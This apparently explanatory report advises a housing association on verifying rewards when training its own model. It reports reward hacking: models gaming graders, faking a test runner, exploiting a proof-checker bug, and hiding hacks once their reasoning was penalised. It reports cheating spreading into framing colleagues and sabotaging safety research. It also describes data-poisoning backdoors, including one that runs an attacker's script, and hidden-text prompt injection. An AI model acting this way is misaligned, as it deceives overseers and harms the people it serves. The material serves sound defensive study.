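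The judge's overall accuracy hides this. It gives the correct verdict on 91% of attempts, but wrong answers are so much more common than right ones that accepting a tenth of them does a lot of damage. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pt*/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

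With the same judge, 93% of the answers that pass are correct if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 16% are correct if it is right 2% of the time. A pass is therefore the weakest evidence of a correct answer on the hardest tasks, where the group probably most wants a better model.

These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the verifiers used in training. In one, a weak AI judge applying medical rubrics had a false-acceptance rate of 10.3% and a false-rejection rate of 6.8%, measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models. Another AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Programs that compare mathematics answers with a key almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". Unit tests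 let more wrong answers through. When researchers had a program search for loopholes in a widely used set of coding tasks, it found faulty fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled.

### Errors a model can learn

How much harm these errors do depends mostly on whether the model can learn to cause them. If the association's judge erred at random, a right answer would score 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.10. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so only the gap of 0.85 matters, and the model would still learn to be right, at roughly 85% of the normal speed. More generally, the gap is

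J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate.

At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

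Real errors usually have a pattern. Suppose that all 80 wrongly accepted answers cite the same general clause, which requires charges to be "reasonable" and so seems to support almost any query. The model can now raise its score by citing that clause every time. To see what happens, assume that training makes each kind of attempt more or less common at a rate equal to its average score minus the average for all attempts. Right answers score 0.95, the catch-all clause scores 1, and other wrong answers score 0:

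| Stage of training | Right answers | Catch-all clause | Other wrong answers | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 8% | 72% | 27% |
| When accuracy peaks | 65% | 33% | 2% | 95% |
| Much later | 50% | 50% | 0% | 98% |

Training makes the model much better at first, because it mostly replaces wrong answers. After that, the catch-all clause slowly replaces right answers, because the judge never rejects it, and the score keeps rising while accuracy falls. A real model might go wrong sooner, because it can use the same sentence on every invoice, whereas it has to search for the right clause each time.

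Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such failures deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With an accurate verifier, the success rate reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the sums properly. But its success rate stopped rising at 64.3%, because every attempt passed and the rewards no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and its success rate fell to 0.6%.

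The word "python" did more harm because attempts containing it were already worse than average before training, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad method. Rare words associated with bad attempts usually did no harm, because they disappeared before the model could exploit them.

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can produce a worse model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, training stalled. They then accepted near misses on only one side. This let through fewer wrong answers, but it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating, and the model ended up less accurate. So a group can't tell from its verifier's error rate alone whether training will go well.

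Wrongly rejecting good answers tends to be less dangerous than accepting bad ones. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but with a delay. Another model kept answering in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

A model doesn't exploit every loophole. Gupta and Joshi's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that faulty coding tests inflated the training score by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out tasks hardly changed. The score exaggerated the model's progress, but the model hadn't learned to cheat. A group can only tell whether a model has learned to cheat or just has an inflated score if it grades its held-out tasks more carefully than its training tasks.

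A group also has to recheck its verifier as the model improves, because the verifier's error rate can change. In the survey, one AI judge working without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Stronger models' mistakes presumably look more like good work.

### Cheating the grader

Many reward-hacking cases are crude. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a promising opening. The model in training learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed.

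In a more ingenious case, one team trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120b on programming tasks and wrote many tests that the model couldn't overwrite or special-case. The team expected it to have to reason about each test, but it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always signals success.

Proof checkers can also mislead a group. A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a badly translated theorem can pass, and the software around the checker can have bugs. In 2025, DeepSeek's Prover V2 exploited such a bug in Lean, the most widely used proof language for this work. In the discussion that followed, GasStationManager (2025) pointed out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that the usual set-up rewards a model for breaking the checker and doesn't alert anyone when this happens. Jason Rute, another participant, thought the bugs would become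 very rare if developers checked proofs with a small, heavily inspected program. That seems right for proofs, but nobody can write a small program to judge a discharge letter.

### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat one grader might also behave worse elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility by training models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

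In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the second experiment with an open-weight Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then tested it in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by inventing a legal violation and blaming a human colleague. Overall, the model behaved worse in these situations after runs in which it had learned to cheat, but not after the other runs.

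Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented the spread. It still cheated on the code, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that hadn't learned to cheat. This is plausibly because learning to break one rule generalises to breaking others, and a model that has permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule. Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same view before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. A group therefore can't rely on a model's stated principles to predict what training will do to it.

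The effect doesn't appear reliably. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several open-weight models learned to cheat consistently but showed wider misbehaviour only on some tests and in some runs. One model framed the colleague in 65% of trials but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4%. The researchers also saw no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. The team that trained GPT-OSS 120b and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 found almost no wider misbehaviour, even after telling the models during training that cheating was evil. A researcher commenting on that work said that several earlier attempts had also failed and that nobody had published them, so the published record probably makes the effect look more common than it is.

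Cheating seems to carry over more readily to similar tasks. In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, training on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm, although all the tasks had a similar structure. If an association's model has learned to cite a catch-all clause on invoices, the association should probably worry less about blackmail than that the model may take the same kind of shortcut in letters to tenants.

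### Penalising what a model admits

Models often mention a shortcut in their written reasoning before taking it. GPT-OSS 120b, for example, frequently wrote "let's cheat". Developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks, and Google has published figures from a training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where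 the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

If those features fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating had more than halved.

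The association should therefore not penalize the model for such remarks. An officer who reads "the checker usually accepts clause 3, so I'll cite that" learns of a flaw in the checker and can fix it. If she marks the model down for writing the sentence, it may stop writing such remarks but keep choosing clauses for the same reason.

A routine training setting could have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues found that adding the usual penalty for drifting from the base model led a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. They suggest this may also happen in ordinary training, but they tested only a few models.

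### AI models as judges

An AI judge's mistakes often come from its preferences. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the association uses the same model to draft answers and mark them, the marks will be too high. If it uses that model as a judge in training, its own model will also learn to write more like the judge, whether or not that suits the association's tenants.

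Judges also favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) used a GPT-4 model to compare answers with a fixed set written by GPT-4. When the model being tested was the same GPT-4 that wrote the set, asking it for longer answers raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. Later judges may be less biased towards length, but a group can test its own by shortening fifty good answers without removing anything of substance and checking whether their scores drop.

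Style can account for much of an apparent improvement. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a judge that marks each step of a solution lost 43% of its gains when researchers reworded its solutions. A stronger judge may only make the problem harder to see. When researchers trained models against judges that reason before deciding, the models learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, more trusted judge meant to expose cheating.

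Splitting the judge's verdict into specific questions seems to help. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard test than specialised reward models, but models trained with it turned out better. This may be because a model has to do several specific things to satisfy a checklist, so a pleasant style isn't enough. The association might therefore ask its judge whether the clause exists, whether it covers this kind of charge and whether the contractor broke it, rather than whether the explanation is good.

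### Training a grader on planted errors

A group could also train a better judge. Inserting a mistake into good work is easier than finding one, so even a fairly weak model can produce labeled examples for a stronger model to learn from. One developer tested this on mathematics by having GPT-4.1 insert subtle mistakes into proofs from a set of 2,000 ProofWiki proofs. The developer then used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o4-mini to state how confident it was that a given proof was sound.

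The test used a different kind of problem, from the 2025 American and International Mathematical Olympiads, for which mathematicians had already marked solutions by several AI models. Each competition has six problems worth 7 points each. On the American one, the trained grader's totals differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 points out of 42, compared with about 11 before training. The grader was closer to the experts than o3, a stronger model, on the American competition but not on the international one. When o3 wrote four solutions to each American problem and the grader picked one, o3's score rose by 32%. When o4-mini did the picking without the training, the score fell.

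Three open-weight models improved only slightly as graders after similar training, which matters to a group that wants to run its own grader. The trained o4-mini was less accurate on stronger models' solutions, where the mistakes are less obvious, and seemed to overrate solutions by OpenAI's reasoning models, especially its own. Twelve problems is also a very small sample.

The reward in this experiment had a flaw that any group could repeat. It was meant to encourage honest doubt, but it favoured overconfidence. When the grader stated its confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, that a proof was sound, it scored *c* if the proof was sound and 1 − *c* if it wasn't. Suppose the grader should be 70% confident. Stating 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while stating complete certainty scores 0.70. Subtracting the squared error from 1 would fix this, since stating 0.7 would then score 0.79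 on average and certainty would score 0.70.

### Does the verifier certify the group's prejudices?

An error that everyone in the group believes may be harder to correct than the errors described so far, which would embarrass a group that noticed them. Suppose the association's officers think that tenants on one estate exaggerate about damp. Of 100 reports from that estate, 60 describe real damp, but the officers have upheld only 40 of those. If the association uses these decisions as its answer key, a model that copies the officers perfectly will score 100%, and a third of the damp homes will go untreated. Having two officers judge the reports independently won't reveal the problem, because they will agree.

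Better judging doesn't help either when the standard is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which researchers trained a model with a rubric and a strong judge that applied it well. Judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of the prompts. The training had improved what the rubric measured, but apparently not what those judges valued.

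The advice to "do your own research" has the same weakness. In *Do your own research!*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues that laypeople who investigate expert questions themselves are likely to end up with fewer true beliefs than if they had accepted expert testimony. They can collect evidence but often can't weigh it, and they may become more confident. Hardwig made a similar point about patients who diagnose themselves.

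Experiments on news support part of this. In five experiments reported in the *Nature* paper *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2023) found that people who searched online to check a recent false article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Their checking failed because they checked against poor material, and a group that builds its tests from its own past decisions runs a similar risk.

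The comparison is limited because the association knows more about its own repairs than an AI company does, so in many respects it is the expert. Levy also grants that lay research can improve people's understanding even when it doesn't lead them to the truth, provided they don't expect it to overturn the experts. Writing a rubric could help a group in the same way, even if the rubric is a poor guide to the facts. A group that rents a model is still exposed to the prejudices of the provider's graders, which it can't inspect. The association can at least open its own answer key and count how often it rejected reports from each estate.

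A group also has authority over only part of what its verifier tests. The association may decide that damp matters more than a broken lift, but not whether a particular wall is damp. If the verifier combines both judgments in a single score, a prejudice about the facts can be mistaken for a local value. The association should therefore score them separately and check the factual judgment against outside evidence, such as a moisture meter reading.

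Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of the same problem on a larger scale. Training could make tools for finding the truth very good at meeting a subtly wrong standard, and people might keep trusting them because the tools recommended themselves. The paper proposes letting outsiders inspect how such tools work and measure what they do. A group that keeps its verifier secret to protect its know-how, as Nadella's argument encourages, makes such inspection harder.

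### Catching the errors

Outside graders are the most direct remedy. Once training is well under way, the association could give 100 answers that the judge accepted to a surveyor or contracts officer from elsewhere, without showing them the judge's verdicts or the rubric. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. If the judge is as bad as the one in the opening example, they will find about 30 wrong answers. They should also check some rejected answers, to find good ones that the judge rejected by mistake.

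Outside marks can also supply part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one in every tenth round of training, which was mostly enough to prevent the stalls. To prevent the collapses, they had to use the accurate verifier every second round, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger word alongside correct sums. Their accurate verifier was a program that cost almost nothing to run. The association would need a person to mark 256 attempts in each of those rounds, so it would probably do better to stop training and repair the judge.

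Planted errors test the verifier with less work. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers of a certain kind, 30 planted examples of that kind have a 96% chance of exposing the flaw. GasStationManager suggests putting false theorems into a prover's training tasks, or a theorem together with its negation, because a "proof" of both would show that the checker is broken. The association could include correct invoices and see whether the judge accepts a reason for querying one. GasStationManager also warns that a developer who discards every model that falls into a trap may end up with a model that has learned to recognise traps.

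Testing with planted errors also reveals only the weaknesses that somebody thought of. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers collected the odd phrases that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen before, but another search found new phrases that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

A group therefore needs to keep changing its tests. Every quarter, the association could replace a third of its test invoices with recent ones that officers have newly judged, and keep the rest so that scores remain comparable. It should also measure the judge's errors on answers from the latest version of the model, since an error rate measured on the base model may no longer apply. If a trick turns up in one test, someone should search the training data for it before the next run.

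The easiest remedy is to keep a record of who disagreed. A group that asks three officers and stores only the majority verdict loses the dissenter's reasons. Suppose one officer, a former builder, is outvoted on 20 invoices, and later correspondence with the contractors shows that she was right about 15 of them. If the association has kept her verdicts, it can correct the answer key, retrain the judge and ask her to write the next set of tests.

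## What does a group still depend on after training its own model?

A housing association that has repaired its verifier still trains only a small adapter on someone else's base model, which supplies most of the finished model's knowledge and behaviour. The association also needs chips, a licence and usually a hosted service, and it may have used another company's model to write practice invoices or grade answers.

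| What others control | What could go wrong | Can the group replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its flaws and slant carry over | Yes, by retraining and retesting |
| The base model's training data | Somebody planted harmful material in it | Only by changing the base model |
| Outside model that writes examples or grades | Its mistakes enter the weights, or its terms forbid the use | Yes, for the next run |
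| Hosted training service | It closes, raises prices or leaks the invoices | Yes, if the group has kept its tasks, verifier and weights |
| Chips | They become scarce or expensive | Partly, by renting elsewhere or using a smaller model |
| Licence | The next version has stricter terms | The group can usually keep using its old copy |

The base model and its data matter most. The association would notice a price rise at once, but a flaw in the base model might never show up in a test on invoices.

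### Inkling and its suppliers

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, in July 2026 as a base for customers to build on. The company trained the 975-billion-weight model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In post-training, Inkling first learned to imitate data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines says that this step only got post-training started and used a small share of the computing. Most of the computing went on reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* makes the role of the other models' data sound larger than it was by placing it in Inkling's "final training phase".

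The chain may go back further. In September 2026, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reported that three American agencies had accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If some of those tokens went into Kimi K2.5, which the accusation doesn't establish, an association that chose Inkling to avoid the big American providers may have a model that learned from theirs through Kimi. Thinking Machines objects to AI companies training each new model on the last one's output, but even though it had raised $2 billion, its own first model shows how hard it is to start without another model's output.

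Customers can learn little about where Inkling's training data came from. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the data came from public sources, third parties or synthetic generation. The company's *Training Data Documentation* adds that collection began in 2025 but doesn't name any datasets.

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on chips from Nvidia, one of its investors. Running a compressed version takes four of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of its older H200s. At $4 an hour each, eight chips running all year would cost about $280,000, so an association with 5,000 invoices would rent access from a company that hosts Inkling. It could change hosts without retraining, because the hosts all start from the same published weights. Nvidia can raise prices or run short of chips, but it doesn't decide which invoices the model queries.

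### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiles the login program, it adds a hidden way to log in. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both tricks to the copy. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, and anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the infected one, which puts the tricks back.

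David A. Wheeler published a detailed answer in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose that a finished compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling source code *s* with A itself. The check uses a second compiler, T, from an independent maker:

1. Compile *s* with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile *s* with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

B's file will look different from A's because A and T translate code differently. But if both translate *s* faithfully, A and B should produce identical output from identical input. Compiling *s* with A gives A, and compiling *s* with B gives C, so A and C should match in every bit. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T doesn't, A and C won't match. T doesn't have to be a good compiler, and it can even contain other tricks, as long as none of them affects this check.

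### Why no such test exists for weights

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies Thompson's warning to AI models, whose users also inherit whatever went into building them. Wheeler's remedy doesn't apply to AI models.

The group needs the model's complete source, which means the training data, the training program and every setting. Few developers publish all of these, though the developers of Switzerland's Apertus do.

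It also needs a process that gives the same result every time. Training uses random numbers, and large groups of chips may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Two runs on the same data therefore normally end with different weights, even without tampering. A developer could remove this randomness with enough care, but an outsider would still have to repeat the whole run to check the result.

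Training data doesn't specify a model's answers as exactly as source code specifies what a program should do. Two honest compilers must agree about *s*, but two honest developers could train on the same 45 trillion tokens and get models that disagree about thousands of questions, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had tampered with anything.

Even repeating the training run exactly would prove only that the weights came from the data. People would still have to read the data to see whether it is harmless, just as they must still read the source code after Wheeler's check. If Inkling's data were all text, one person reading day and night at 300 words a minute would need about 200,000 years to read it.

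Researchers are therefore trying to find tampering in the finished model. They mostly study backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base model and correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. The models were small, though, and the method needs a trusted base model, which is what the association wants to check. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

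Other methods have similar limits. Khilar cites one that works by running the suspect model. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Another, which examines only the weights, separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when the models had 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it rated a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Cryptographers have proved that in certain networks, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection would reveal. Those proofs don't cover language models that acquired a backdoor from poisoned data, so detection may still be possible there.

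### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can poison it without access to the developer's computers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. A bigger dataset didn't weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's data. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more useful attack may take more documents.

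Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They wrote ordinary-looking technical documents which stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. These documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training was clean. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, had 32 attempts at each request containing such a path, and it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of those requests. A success rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce that figure. The model almost never issued the command without the trigger, and it did as well on ordinary tests as a clean model.

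That is about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. The attack still worked occasionally with about 500,000. It also succeeded more often on larger models, rising from 13.1% at 600 million weights, but nobody has shown that this trend continues to models as large as Inkling.

Renting a model doesn't avoid this risk, because providers also train on the web. Semgrep, a security company, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The association can also limit the damage without finding a backdoor. This particular attack fails if the association's model can only return a decision and a clause number and can't run commands.

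### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that writes training examples can pass on more than their content. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. Traits can persist even after developers remove every trace of them from the data (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that unwanted behaviour also passed through harmless data in two other models, though in one of them only after the researchers had altered the teacher strongly enough.

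Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Models with the same base turn weights into text in much the same way, so training the student on almost anything the teacher writes moves its weights towards the teacher's. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 started from different weights, so this hidden transfer probably didn't happen between them, although Inkling could still have copied opinions or mistakes plainly visible in the text.

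A test by the company CTGT fits this pattern. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model refused or softened answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and the new model didn't. But CTGT started from a different base model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and used training material about finance. A reader of CTGT's post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, asked whether such narrow data made the result self-evident. CTGT also sells distilled models, and it tested only one pair of models.

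The association should be more careful with its own earlier models. If one version has learned to cite the catch-all clause, and staff use it to write practice invoices for a new version built from the same base, the new version might learn the habit too, even if staff delete every example that mentions the clause.

### Political slant

Open-weight models can also reflect their makers' politics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A group that works in Chinese would therefore learn little about this bias from an English test. In an earlier evaluation, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models.

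The American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but academic work supports part of the finding. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favours China, though it also rates some Western leaders highly. American models may be subject to the same influence. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that traced material from China's controlled media into CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. This matters little when a model is processing invoices, but it could matter to an investment firm that asks a model about the risks in Chinese property.

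### How much a short training run removes

Developers can often correct a fault they know about. For example, Thomson Reuters made its base model much more politically neutral. Cognition, which sells a programming tool, says that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse on human-rights grounds. Cognition says it trained its own model, SWE-1.7, which is built on K2.7, specifically to fix this.

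Training on other, clean data removes much less of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after each stage of clean post-training, and its success rate went from 92.0% to 91.3% to 92.7%. The success rate of a backdoor with a rarer trigger started at 13.1% and ended at 10.5%. Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining weakened a backdoor only slowly.

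This is unsurprising given how GRPO works. If none of the association's 1,000 invoices contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears during training, so the reward never discourages it. A penalty for drifting from the base model would even help to preserve it.

### Licences and providers' terms

Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Thinking Machines can't revoke the licence for people who keep to its conditions, so the association's copy is fairly safe. Access to the next base model is less certain. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, says newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* adds that Washington and Beijing have both signalled that they may restrict such models.

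As of mid-October 2026, the United States hadn't added any Chinese company to its trade blacklist over the alleged copying of American models, though Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was already on it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November it was considering a milder step, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A group that expects to retrain every year should therefore check that its tasks and verifier work with base models from at least two countries.

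Using a rented model to train one's own raises a different legal problem. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. An invoice checker used only within the association probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but one sold to other landlords might. The same question arises whether the checker is trained on examples from OpenAI's models or on grades they give. The association could ask OpenAI for written permission or use an open-weight model whose licence allows this use.

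Providers also enforce such rules technically. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect large-scale copying. Zhou says that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, to make the model's reasoning harder to extract. Ordinary customers whose software relied on such edits would have had to change it.

### Looking after the model

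A group that runs its own model takes over work that a provider would otherwise do, most urgently security. A contractor could hide "approve this invoice" in white text on a white page for the model to read. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions of this sort. If someone finds a new trick, a provider can fix its model for every customer, whereas the association has to hear about it, retrain its model and test it again. The association also has to protect the adapter, which may have memorised confidential contract terms.

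Some base models have much stronger built-in safeguards than others. On FORTRESS, a test of requests related to weapons and violence, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling resisted 78% of harmful requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 36%, and the rented Claude Fable 5 resisted 96%. But Fable 5 answered only 55% of similar-looking harmless requests, while Inkling answered 96%.

Fine-tuning can weaken these safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on only harmless examples made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Thinking Machines says it is still studying how training on its service affects safety. In Inkling's model card, it advises anyone who deploys the model to add filters and monitoring, and not to use it for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without further training, testing and human oversight. The association should rerun a safety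 test after each training run, particularly if tenants will talk to the model directly.

### Does wide access spread dangerous abilities?

People can also remove safeguards on purpose. The House committee estimates that stripping them from Zhipu's latest open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. An American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as a model that American developers had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. The committee also points to break-ins at several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

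Testing supports the concern, with some limits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best rented models. The network had no active defenders, and the rented models ran with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 was therefore less capable than the rented models, but its safeguards wouldn't prevent a criminal from using its full ability.

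Providers can block an abusive customer, but developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observes that most ideas about AI safety policy rest on control, which the spread of capable open models undermines. Albergotti similarly argues from CTGT's result that if censorship is easy to remove, so are other restrictions.

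Thinking Machines replies that concentrated control is dangerous too. It addresses the harm that wide access can do by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate. The company would give better tools to the many people making these decisions. The government order that switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 shows how much a single point of control can affect, although the government was trying to prevent misuse.

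Both dangers are real, but they don't apply equally to every model. Checking invoices or sorting repair requests takes a fairly modest base model, so a rule against publishing the models best at cyberattacks would have little effect on most groups. It would be a bigger setback for anyone who shares Thinking Machines' hope that many independent owners will shape the most capable AI. The rule wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

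As a partial compromise, a hosted training service could refuse jobs that strip out safeguards but otherwise let customers choose their tasks and rewards. The service would then decide which training is acceptable, so a hospital that wanted a model to answer frank questions about poisons would need the service's permission.

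## How can AI reasoning be checked without training a model?

A group can check a model's reasoning without training anything, and most of the methods work just as well on a rented model. Some methods establish more than others. A proof checker can confirm every step of an argument, while a second model's approval may only reflect a mistake that both models share. Even the strongest method leaves some things unchecked, such as whether somebody asked the right question, and the group has to take those on trust.

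### Proofs that a program checks

In a proof language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a program can check every step. Other programs can help find the steps, and an AI model can write the whole proof, but a small program called the kernel must check all of it. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, and the next step concludes that 12 is even. The kernel checks that it has already accepted both statements and that the conclusion follows from them by one of a fixed set of rules. It applies the same check no matter who wrote the step, even if the author is a model that has cheated before.

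People check proofs more slowly and less reliably. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

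In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its roughly 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Anthropic's current price for Fable 5.2 output.

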